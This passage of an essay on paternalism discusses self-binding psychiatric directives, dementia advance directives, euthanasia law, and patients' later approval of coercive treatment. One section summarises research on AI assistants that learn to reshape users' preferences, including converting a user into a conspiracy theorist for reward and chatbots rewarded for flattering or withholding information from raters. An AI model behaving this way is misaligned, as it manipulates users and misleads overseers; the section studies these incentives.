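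They also found that members were less interested in contracts to exercise more if they were told how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. People who understand their own weakness have more reason to fear the penalty, even though they may also want more protection from that weakness. Someone with a 30% chance of missing the target gives up $24 on average by choosing the conditional $80, so the contract is worthwhile only if they value the extra exercise at more than that. Members who were randomly given the 12-visit contract went to the gym about 3.5 more times. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by the equivalent of $8 to $19, even after counting the benefits of exercise.

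The Philippine smokers seem to have known better what they were doing. Those who signed were more likely than the rest to say they wanted to quit and that they already avoided situations that made them want to smoke. Still, Caplan has a point that demand for commitment is small. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson could list only a few pure commitment devices that behavioural economists hadn't invented, such as web-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He adds that participants in experiments often restrict their own options when doing so is free but rarely pay to do it.

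A signature is therefore weaker evidence of a considered judgement than it looks. A supporter could use the gym researchers' check and ask whether the person would have agreed as readily to the opposite. The supporter could also ask whether the person has broken similar resolutions before, and what they think went wrong.

### Directives for the next episode of illness

Seneca wrote of people who had once lost control of themselves while sick and then ordered that nobody obey them when they were in bad health. Self-binding directives serve the same purpose in psychiatry. Patients use them to ask clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time, whereas they often use ordinary advance directives to refuse treatment.

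Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes, and in each she spent her savings or lost her job. While she is well, she meets her psychiatrist and a close friend. The psychiatrist first checks that she has capacity, meaning that she can understand and weigh the decision. The three of them then list the signs that an episode is starting, such as sleeping three hours a night or booking flights she can't afford. She writes down which hospital and medicines she would accept, which she wouldn't, and how long treatment may last. She signs the document and gives copies to everyone who may need it.

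When the signs appear, her friend calls the clinic, and a clinician checks that what is happening matches her description. If she refuses help, the clinicians treat her anyway, within the law's limits. After she recovers, they review with her what happened, and she can revise or cancel the directive.

The hardest decision is when to step in. Mania often builds over several days, and the woman may still have capacity when she first stops sleeping. If clinicians wait until she has clearly lost capacity, her savings may be gone. But on Dworkin's view, a refusal she makes while she still has capacity is a fresh decision that cancels the directive. A directive that takes effect only after she loses capacity is much easier to justify, but it may come too late to do what she wanted.

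In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers to an online survey from 565 people in the UK who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Self-binding directives were endorsed by 82%, while 12% rejected them and 7% were ambivalent. Among those in favour, 89% said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Those against raised practical problems and human rights, and some argued that their thinking when unwell was valid.

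The respondents were volunteers, and most were probably well when they answered, so the survey may reflect only what they want when calm. This matters less here than it would for Ahab, who could only guess the day before the iron what it would feel like. People with bipolar disorder have usually been through at least one episode and lived with the results. They still forget things, and agreeing with directives in principle is easier than signing one, but their views are unusually well informed for considered judgements about a heated state.

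The law differs a good deal between countries. The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has governed them since 2020. Anyone aged sixteen or over who has capacity can draw one up with the clinician responsible for their care, setting out when compulsory care should start and stop. Even with a directive, a judge still has to authorise the care.

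In England and Wales, adults can make a legally binding advance refusal of treatment, although doctors can often override it when they treat a detained patient for mental disorder. Adults cannot make a similarly binding advance decision to accept treatment. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that October, provides for "advance choice documents", in which people record while they have capacity what they would want if they became unwell. Health services will have to help people make these documents, and clinicians will have to consider them. The government planned to bring the Act into force in stages over about ten years.

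A request for early admission in one of these documents won't authorise detention by itself. The Act also tightens the criteria for detention by requiring a risk of serious harm. This protects people who never want to go to hospital. But if a woman has asked in writing to be admitted at the first sign of mania, others could have to wait longer than before to admit her.

### Margo and her earlier self

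Episodes of mania usually end, but most people with dementia never return to the view they held when they were well. Dworkin discussed their situation in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, had reported that she painted the same picture again and again, loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

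Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she still had full capacity, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Years later, she has dementia and gets an illness that doctors could easily treat. Dworkin argued, for two reasons, that they should let her die.

The first reason concerns her autonomy. Dworkin argues that we respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives by their own values. The common view that we let people choose because they usually know their own interests best doesn't explain why we let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking, or giving up treatment so that someone else can have it. A patient with serious dementia can no longer shape her life this way, but she could when she signed the document, and her last years were part of the life she was shaping.

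Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient like Margo pleads for treatment, respect for her autonomy requires doctors to refuse. He allows that they may be unable to bring themselves to refuse, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but insists that treating her would still violate her autonomy. He also limits the argument to people who decided in advance about the situation they are now in. Relatives who say "She would have hated this" may help show what is in a patient's interests, but they can't claim to be carrying out her decision.

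The second reason concerns what is good for her, and Hawkins (2014) sets out the argument in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as Margo's interest in enjoying her sandwiches, from critical interests, which depend on a person's judgements about what makes a life good. A proud and independent woman may care how her life ends, as a novelist cares about the last chapter. Dworkin thinks that critical interests matter more, that fulfilling one can benefit a person who no longer knows or cares about it, and that patients like Margo have only experiential interests left. Together, these claims imply that dying is better for her, even though she is enjoying herself.

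The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that many people take life as it comes and don't particularly care about its overall shape. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia, and they can't revise their instructions once they find out what it is like for them. Dresser therefore thought that doctors should give more weight to the interests of the patient in front of them.

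The objection about ignorance is strong in practice, because people predict their reactions to pain badly. But it doesn't cover every case. Hawkins describes Rupina, who already knew a lot about Alzheimer's when she refused future treatment. She knew, for example, that some patients are quite content, but she disliked the idea of her life ending with a phase of dementia. She is now in the middle stage of the disease, is happy most of the time, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Then she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

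In an earlier article (1986), Dresser raised the more radical doubt that the patient may not be the same person who signed the document. If she isn't, following it would be like letting one neighbour refuse treatment for another. Dworkin believed that identity survives even severe dementia, but admitted that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his arguments.

Dowie examines two attempts at a compromise. Allen Buchanan proposes that a directive should lose force gradually as the psychological links between the earlier and later selves weaken. Alasdair Maclean compares the earlier self to a parent making decisions for a child. Dowie objects that dying generally breaks those links too, at least for a short time, so both proposals would deprive most dying people of the right to refuse treatment. Treating a patient as a new person is also hard to do consistently, since nobody thinks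 Rupina's husband has become a widower or that her pension should stop.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's assumption that people who can no longer see their lives as a whole have no critical interests. She argued that people can value something without any view of their lives as a whole. One of her examples is Dr. B, an Alzheimer's patient who took pride in helping a psychologist with his research and dismissed the activities at his day centre as "filler". He enjoyed the research and also thought it was worth doing. On Jaworska's account, a patient who still has values can have a claim to autonomy, and others should help by working out how to put those values into practice.

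This correction is convincing, and it makes the wishes of a patient in the middle stage of dementia much harder to dismiss. But as Hawkins notes, it is compatible with part of Dworkin's view. The patient's earlier values may still count towards what is good for her, so someone could argue that they outweigh her present ones. And once she can no longer value anything, her earlier values might be the only ones that count.

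Hawkins rejects the idea that past desires bear on a person's present good. We may have excellent moral reasons to let people make their own decisions, but that doesn't make the results good for them. People often get what they had carefully decided they wanted and find that they are no better off. She also denies that improving the overall shape of someone's life is by itself a reason to do something for that person's sake. She concludes that antibiotics would be best for Rupina.

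Hawkins deliberately leaves open whether respect for Rupina's directive should prevail anyway. If Hawkins is right about Rupina's good, a supporter faces a conflict between doing what is best for Rupina and doing what Rupina decided. Dworkin avoids this conflict only by holding that dying of a curable infection is good for a contented woman who is afraid of death, which is very hard to believe.

Franklin-Hall's condition might help with the other half of the problem. If Rupina no longer cares at all about avoiding a demented phase, her directive expresses a value she used to have, and it is doubtful that she can bind herself by it. One could reply that she lost the value through brain damage rather than a change of heart, so it is still hers, just as a sleeping man's values are still his. But Rupina, unlike the sleeping man, now has other values and tells her carers that she is afraid to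 die.

Philosophers have given a lot of attention to happy patients like Margo and Rupina, but Hawkins stresses that they aren't typical. Many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious, and for some of them the directive and their present interests may support the same decision.

### Asking in advance for death

In 2012, a Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease signed a request to be euthanized if she ever had to move into a nursing home for people with dementia. In 2015 she revised it, writing that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was 74 and living in a nursing home, where she was distressed for much of the day. She no longer understood the word "euthanasia". She sometimes said she wanted to die, but at other times said things weren't that bad yet.

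Her doctor concluded that she was suffering unbearably and that the written request still applied. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She tried to get up during the injections, and members of her family held her until the doctor finished.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court endorsed that judgment in April 2020. It held that doctors may act on an earlier written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will, provided they meet the law's other requirements. One of these is that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors don't have to follow the request's exact wording and may consider what else they know about her intentions. They must also consider whether anything she now says or does is a reason not to go ahead.

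The woman had tried to settle the matter in advance, but her doctor still had to decide what she meant. "When I think the time is right" seems to leave the decision to her later self, who could no longer make it. One could read the words as a safeguard that still applied, or as a request that would have been pointless if dementia itself invalidated it. The Supreme Court's approach allows doctors to choose the second reading, and their own views of life with dementia may influence that choice.

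The requirement of unbearable suffering also keeps the judgment from going as far as Dworkin does. A Dutch doctor couldn't lawfully end Margo's life, because she is happy.

Quebec has tried to leave less to interpretation. Since 30 October 2024, people there with a serious and incurable illness that will leave them without capacity have been able to request medical aid in dying in advance. With a professional's help, they must describe the signs that should later show it is time to provide that aid, such as no longer recognising their children. They can also name someone they trust to alert the clinic when those signs appear. To receive the aid, they must also appear to be suffering unbearably and lastingly. Canada's Criminal Code made no exception for such requests when the rules took effect, so Quebec's prosecution service announced that it would not charge professionals who followed them.

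If the patient refuses when the time comes, the professionals must respect her refusal, even though she no longer has the capacity to consent. She therefore decides in advance what would justify ending her life, but can still veto it later. This arrangement is sensible when a mistake would be fatal, but someone must still judge whether a woman who pushes a needle away is refusing to die or only objecting to the needle.

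### What would ordinary people do?

On the traditional view in bioethics and law, Margo's earlier decision prevails because she had capacity when she made it and lacks capacity now. Many lay people disagree. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues report a 2023 experiment by Earp and others that described a patient with dementia who lacked capacity. Among participants who thought the patient was still their "true self", the overwhelming majority followed the patient's current wishes over the advance instructions.

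Toomey and colleagues then tested whether people decide differently for themselves than for others. They asked 1,445 Americans, nearly all aged 50 or under, to consider a future illness that would be fatal without treatment. Some participants thought about themselves, some about their best friend, and some about a stranger called Robin. After recording a preference for or against treatment, they watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, to represent the passing of many years. They then read that the person was in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and a treatable fatal illness, and now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. This is how many participants followed the later wish:

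| Person with dementia | Refused treatment before, wants it now | Wanted treatment before, refuses it now |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 59% | 54% |
| Their best friend | 77% | 63% |
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |

Most people followed the later wish in every case, but they were more willing to overrule their own later selves than anyone else's. About half thought they would still be their true selves, compared with 75% who thought this of the stranger who now wanted treatment. In most of the cases, people who thought the true self had survived were also more likely to follow the later wish. The experiment can't show which judgment led to the other.

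Patients who later wanted treatment were also generally happy, and those who later refused it were generally depressed, so some participants may have been responding to the patient's mood more than to the later wish. Participants chose their own earlier preference, while the researchers assigned the stranger's at random, so some may have stuck to their own to be consistent. Consistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants also supplied the earlier preference for their best friend and then treated the friend almost the same as the stranger.

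If real decisions follow the same pattern, people who sign a directive will overestimate how likely others are to follow it. The friend who has to carry it out will see a cheerful woman who wants antibiotics, and may well give them to her. Yet even among participants who had refused future treatment for themselves, 59% thought they should get it if they later asked for it. Most of these participants would therefore reject Dworkin's conclusion about Margo in their own case. People who sign a formal directive may feel more strongly, and participants weren't told that anyone had put their wishes in writing.

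### When nobody comes back to confirm the directive

The woman with bipolar disorder and Rupina could both say almost the same thing, "Ignore what I say when I'm ill", but their supporters are in very different positions because the first woman has been manic before and knows both states she is comparing. Rupina had read about dementia and perhaps watched a parent go through it, but she had never had it herself.

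The first woman will also probably recover within weeks or months. She can then tell her friend that he called the clinic too early, or that one of the medicines was worse than the mania, and change the directive before the next episode. Her complaints are useful whether or not her approval would justify what he did. The person deciding for Rupina will never learn from her whether he read her directive correctly. If he follows it, she will die of pneumonia, and if he doesn't, she will live on without ever regaining the outlook from which she could object.

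Finally, overriding the first woman takes away some weeks of her freedom to protect values she will probably go on living by. Following Rupina's directive would take away everything she has left, and the Rupina who wrote it will not return to enjoy the result. It is therefore reasonable to demand much more of a dementia directive before letting it override a patient who is content and wants to live. It should at least show that she had considered this possibility, as Rupina's does and many others probably don't.

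These reasons weaken as the disease advances. Late in dementia, a patient may no longer want anything that bears on the decision, and following her directive then doesn't override any current wish. What others owe her at that stage is a separate question. After the diagnosis, she often still has capacity for a while as she begins to find out what the illness is like. A supporter who wants to know whether an old directive still stands should ask her then, and ask specifically what to do if she turns out to be happy later.

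## Does later approval justify the support that produced it?

When someone has left no instructions, a supporter may act in the expectation that the person will approve later. A mother makes her son practise the violin every evening, though he would rather play football, because she thinks he will be glad of it at thirty. A psychiatrist detains a patient who insists he isn't ill, expecting him to agree with the decision once he recovers. If these predictions come true, the person seems to confirm that the supporter was right. This would be a good answer to the charge of imposition, except that the violin lessons may themselves have caused the son's approval.

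### The "thank you" theory

In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some compulsory treatment with what he called the "thank you" theory. His test is whether a reasonable person who was as ill as the patient, and suffering as much, would give up some freedom in that particular hospital in exchange for the results treatment usually has in similar cases. A squalid hospital with a poor record could fail the test however ill the patient was. Despite the theory's name, the test doesn't depend on whether the patient is later grateful.

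In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) was thinking mainly of parents. In a passage that the philosopher Eric Chwang quotes, Dworkin compares a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will one day see the point of them. He calls this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

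Parents who expect a child's later approval may not get it, though. Suppose two mothers insist on violin lessons for equally good reasons, and only one of the sons is glad of it at thirty. It would be strange to say that only his mother was justified, when neither mother could have known how her son would feel.

Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, bases a theory on consent. It allows a supporter to override someone's right to choose only if the person consents, beforehand or afterwards, or would consent if asked or told the relevant facts. Carter needs some provision for hypothetical consent, because a man whose friend pulls him out of the path of a car might die of a heart attack before he can consent. But this provision also lets a supporter dismiss any lasting complaint by saying that the person still hasn't understood the facts. According to Chwang, Carter's critics found a good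 deal wrong with the theory.

A more modest view treats later approval as evidence. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* returns to Mill's man on the unsafe bridge and supposes that he condemns the bystander who grabbed him. His complaint doesn't make the grab wrong if the bystander didn't know he would object, but it would make grabbing him again wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer took a similar view of psychiatric patients. If a reasonable number of them later approve of their treatment, that doesn't cancel their earlier refusals, but it suggests that doctors were right not to give those refusals too much weight.

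### What patients say afterwards

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 people within two days of their arrival at two American psychiatric hospitals. They managed to interview 270 of them again about a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who had at first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally thought they needed it changed their minds.

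Some of those 64 patients had gone into hospital voluntarily despite their doubts. Of those who went involuntarily, 61% still believed they hadn't needed to go. Patients who felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds; 20 of 45 did, compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't feel coerced.

Even patients who later decided they had needed admission didn't seem grateful for it. Gardner and colleagues asked patients at both interviews how much pressure people had put on them, how fairly staff had treated them, and how they felt about being admitted. On average, these answers hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the patients who revised their views were simply in a better mood and more positive about everything. It also suggests that "I needed it" and "I'm glad you made me" are separate judgements, and the first is much more common.

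Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed 18 studies. In the studies that covered patients' later views, between 33% and 81% of involuntary patients considered their admission justified or their treatment helpful. The range is wide partly because researchers worded their questions differently and asked them at different times.

In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues asked involuntary patients in eleven European countries, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as approval. The share who approved was 55% after one month and 63% after three. At three months, 24% answered 10 and 13% answered 0.

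The 63% is uncertain because many patients dropped out. The researchers interviewed 2,326 people in the first week but only 1,613 at three months, of whom roughly 1,020 approved. Approval in the original group could therefore range from 44%, if all the dropouts disapproved, to 74%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, since the dropouts resembled the others in age, sex and diagnosis. But about half of the eligible patients never gave a first interview, and patients who are angry with a hospital may be more reluctant than others to talk to a researcher on the ward.

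Approval may not keep growing either. At 20 English hospitals that Priebe and colleagues used for comparison, 45% of patients approved of their admission after one month and 50% after three. A year after admission, researchers could still interview about a quarter of eligible English patients, and 40% of those interviewed thought their admission had been justified. The group who answered was different each time, so the figures don't show whether individual patients changed their minds.

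At three months, approval ranged from 46% to 86% across countries, and differences remained after the researchers took account of patients' diagnoses and living situations. People in some countries may give more positive answers, but hospital treatment also differs between countries and seems to affect approval. In an analysis of 1,353 patients in ten European countries, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 58% of those whom staff had medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest.

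A yes-or-no answer also hides a common mixed view. Some former patients whom Katsakou and others interviewed at length said that they had needed urgent treatment and that the hospital had prevented something worse, but that a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough. Many participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* also accepted that they had needed to be in hospital, particularly to regain weight, but viewed inpatient care negatively overall. Gratitude seems more common in some groups. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a review of research, found that many young people with anorexia were later grateful for compulsory treatment, especially if they had good relationships with their carers and clinicians.

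So a psychiatrist who detains a patient can reasonably hope the patient will later agree that he needed it, but shouldn't count on it, and has much less reason to expect thanks. This evidence is useful, but it comes only from people who went into hospital. To know whether their approval favours treatment, we would also have to ask similar people whom doctors had left alone. If most of them wished someone had stepped in, the case for intervening would be strong. If most were glad nobody had, each group would be approving of whatever had happened to it.

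### Two philosophers and one appointment

Stuart Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* describes an extreme case of this problem. A man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year he wants to live another year, and it's predictable that he always will. He dies at a hundred if a supporter follows his long-term preference, but never dies if the supporter follows his short-term preference each time.

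We could ask the man which preference should win, but he has no settled view, and his answer would depend on how we put the question. Armstrong then supposes that we manage the man's diary and choose which of two philosophers he meets first. Professor Long will persuade him to follow his long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz his short-term ones. Whichever he meets first will convince him for good. We can't leave the diary empty, because he has to meet one of them.

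If he meets Long, he becomes sure that a century is enough, and at ninety-nine he is content to die the following year. If he meets Kurtz, he is glad on every birthday that he is still alive. Either way, he will approve of the meeting we arranged, so predicting his approval doesn't help us decide which meeting to arrange.

Counting the years in which he approves would favour Kurtz, but only because Kurtz's advice gives him more years of life. Counting this way would repeat the mistake in Bricker's case of the man with cancer, where a longer life scored higher even though the man never preferred it.

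A supporter can still use predicted approval to reject plans the person would regret, but not to choose between two plans he would endorse equally. If we knew that Kurtz's advice would leave the man miserable at a hundred and twenty, wishing he had met Long, we would have a good reason to book Long.

Real conversations rarely fix anyone's views permanently, and most people could talk to both Long and Kurtz. But milder versions of the case are common. Sunstein's Thomas, for example, will end up content with having the operation or with not having it, depending on what his doctor stresses.

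### A pill for wanting a different life

Perhaps approval should count only if the supporter didn't create it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a rule of this kind with the case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Heathwood (2024) examines Dorsey's argument, and both philosophers accept that Faith would be equally well off either way. Dorsey nevertheless thinks that taking the pill would be imprudent. The pill would make her want to be a pilot, but Dorsey denies that a desire can count in favour of an act if she will have that desire only because of the act.

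This rule handles some of the earlier cases well. Suppose a manic woman's episode would end without treatment, leaving her with no savings and wishing somebody had treated her. She would then favour treatment whether or not she got it, so her approval counts. The rule discards the approval that Long or Kurtz would produce, which seems right, but it doesn't resolve the man's original conflict.

Heathwood's counterexamples are about choices people make for themselves. In one, there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought a little longer. Dorsey's rule implies that she has more reason to become an astronaut at once than to go on thinking, which is hard to accept. In another, Riesen is choosing between white and grey paint for his house. He prefers white now and would prefer grey if he thought for longer, but he will be happy with whichever he picks. The rule implies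 that he should hurry up and choose white, but Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter what he does.

Heathwood's last case is the most convincing. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't care about the weather now, but he will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold. But he will like the cold only because he took the drug, so under Dorsey's rule his liking it can't count in the drug's favour.

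Heathwood concludes that changing your desires to fit the world is just as prudent as changing the world to fit your desires, and that Faith has equal reason to do either. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that a friend may slip the pill into Faith's coffee, because she now wants very much to be an astronaut and would object. Steven, by contrast, has no present wish that the drug would override. So a supporter might adopt the narrower rule that approval they create can count when the person has no objection, but can't by itself outweigh an existing objection. Under this rule, the violinist's mother needs a reason beyond the gratitude her lessons will produce, such as the value of music or the limited weight of a seven-year-old's views about his future.

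Under another proposed limit, later approval counts if the person would have accepted the process that produced it beforehand, even without knowing where it would lead. Faith would probably reject the pill but agree to think for another hour, knowing that she might change her mind. This explains why thinking seems harmless and the pill doesn't, though both could produce the same preference. The limit also fits Stone's test, which is based on what a reasonable person would accept in exchange for treatment.

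But people sometimes refuse a process that would do them good. A member of a cult may refuse to read anything critical of it, yet be glad years later that his sister made him talk to former members. If his earlier refusal settles the matter, he stays in the cult. Like a self-binding directive, this limit gives the earlier self much power over the later one. It also can't apply to a small child, who has no settled outlook by which to accept or reject an upbringing. And it doesn't resolve the case of Armstrong's man, who might happily agree to a conversation with either philosopher.

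### An assistant that can change what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem into mathematical form for AI assistants and recommendation systems, which are trained to satisfy users but can also change what users want. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant instead learns to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more. She ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

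In their model, a person is in some state of mind θ (theta) at each step, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function R gives a score to each action the assistant takes, and the scores depend on θ. The assistant's actions can also change θ. Leaving out the outside situation, an assistant that takes actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on tries to maximise:

R(a₁, θ) + R(a₂, θ) + R(a₃, θ) + …

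The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use at each step, because the same action can score high under one state of mind and low under another.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to that state. These are the scores:

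| Bob's state of mind | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there are ten steps, and Bob's state of mind at each step determines that step's score. If the system does nothing, the total is 100. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. To get the higher total, the system converts him. With two steps, conversion would total 0 and doing nothing 20, but with three or more, conversion has the higher total.

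If the final Bob scores everything, the incentive to convert him is even stronger. A single step is enough, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100. This is the "thank you" theory applied without limits. If the original Bob scores everything, he gives conversion −1,000 and the system leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, under the same rule the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

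An assistant that follows a person's original preferences may still influence that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition on his own, but if an assistant motivates him, he will become a poet and hate it. An assistant that follows his original preferences will therefore push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he becomes.

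Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an assistant would do under each one if it started with the original Bob, or with Derek before he had written any poetry.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step |
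| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the assistant | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the assistant may not alter how their state of mind develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
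| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Only the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone regardless of the designer's views. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", and "Pareto" means that the assistant also can't improve the plan for one state of mind without making it worse for another.) But assistants following these rules often do nothing. Under the constrained real-time objective, a therapy chatbot could offer little therapy, because it may not alter how its user's state of mind develops. ParetoUD allows changes that every version of the person welcomes, but one version's objection can block a plan.

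ParetoUD can also permit influence that many people would dislike. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. ParetoUD recommends that the assistant make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether this is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues also show why no formula of this kind is likely to suit every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energised, she will want such nudges, even for times when she is tired. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. An objective that uses only the scores and how the states change must treat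 the two cases alike, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs further information, such as whether the assistant is deceiving the person.

Changing Bob's scores would not settle the conflict. If he really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should arguably score it −10,000 instead of −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could continue this forever. As with the woman's diaries, the result depends on a scale that neither self can set for the other.

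Carroll and colleagues think that some common ways of training AI systems resemble the more troubling objectives. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, since users click according to what they want at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, is closer to the final objective. This training can reward a chatbot for flattering the people who judge it or hiding information from them.

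Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, because the user loses trust only later. One that plans further ahead can account for that loss, but it also has time to benefit from changing the user, as in Bob's case.

Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that the designer already knows every state of mind a person could reach and what the person would want in each, so better information about users wouldn't remove the conflict. The model also can't directly record what people think about the process of being changed, so it can't fully express the requirement that the person must have accepted the process beforehand. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about the process in future work.

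The two cautious objectives also require a clear definition of doing nothing. Armstrong's man has to meet one of the philosophers, and a recommendation system has to show its users something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait as the default, ParetoUD would have allowed the system to show news only if every version of the user liked it at least as much as clickbait.

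## What is owed to a future self who will have no preferences?

Bob and Derek want something at every stage, so a designer can always consult some version of them. Other people reach a stage at which they have no preferences to consult. The woman who left her diaries with a friend may die before the friend decides what to do with them. A patient may permanently lose consciousness, and a teenager may become so depressed that she wants nothing. Each would then be a preference-free self, meaning a stage of a person, or their state after death, in which they have no preferences about the matter.

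Anyone who thinks that helping people means serving their preferences then faces a short argument:

1. A supporter owes a person something only because of preferences that the person holds.
2. The later self will hold no preferences about the matter.
3. So the supporter will owe the later self nothing.

The supporter still has to decide what to do about the diaries or the ventilator. They can either follow the earlier self's preferences, which prevail because the future self has none to compete with them, or rely on values that aren't the person's. Critics who make the imposition charge say supporters have been doing the latter all along.

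The argument depends heavily on what "holds" means. The word might cover only what someone wants at this moment, or also wishes that are dormant, date from ten years ago, or will return next spring. Most replies to the argument broaden the meaning in one of these ways, and the broader meanings don't all help the same people.

### Four ways of wanting nothing

| Case | Will the person want things again? | Will anyone be there to approve or object? |
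|---|---|---|
| Death | No | No |
| Permanent unconsciousness | No | No, though the body is alive |
| Temporary loss of all desire | Yes, if they live | Yes, once they recover |
| Desire given up on purpose | Perhaps | Yes, though they may not mind either way |

Death and permanent unconsciousness may be much the same for the person, but they differ for her supporters. Doctors and relatives may have to decide for years whether to keep treating an unconscious patient. Unlike the teenager's parents, who will probably hear from their daughter whether they were right, they will never hear from the patient.

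The Effective Altruism Forum post *why only conscious preferences matter* claims that a preference matters only when someone can pay attention to it. It is more sensible to say that a patient under anaesthetic can do this, because she will soon be awake, than to require that she can do it at that very moment. On the stricter reading, her preferences would not matter until she woke up, but almost nobody thinks a surgeon may use that time to perform an extra operation that she refused. The looser reading protects her, but not a patient who will never wake.

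The last and least familiar case in the table is a monk who trains himself for thirty years to want nothing, and succeeds. If we look only at present desires, he is in the same position as the depressed teenager, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. A supporter who leaves the monk in peace but takes the teenager to a doctor must be considering something besides their present desires.

### The teenager who wants nothing

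The example of the teenager comes from an online discussion of "Puzzles for Everyone", an essay by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell that is listed in his *Good Thoughts (substack) 2022 review* (Chappell 2022). Chappell argues that some of the hardest problems in ethics face every theory, not just utilitarianism. One of them is whether it is good in itself to create happy people. On "neutral" views it is not, and although we should make people happy, we have no obligation to create more happy people.

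Michael St. Jules, who writes on ethics, replied that neutrality is also attractive within a single life. Without it, a supporter could in principle override everything a person now wants, as long as they also gave the person strong new desires and satisfied those. The system that converts Bob does roughly this. St. Jules preferred to treat desires the way neutral views treat people, so that satisfying existing desires is good, but creating a new desire and then satisfying it is no gain.

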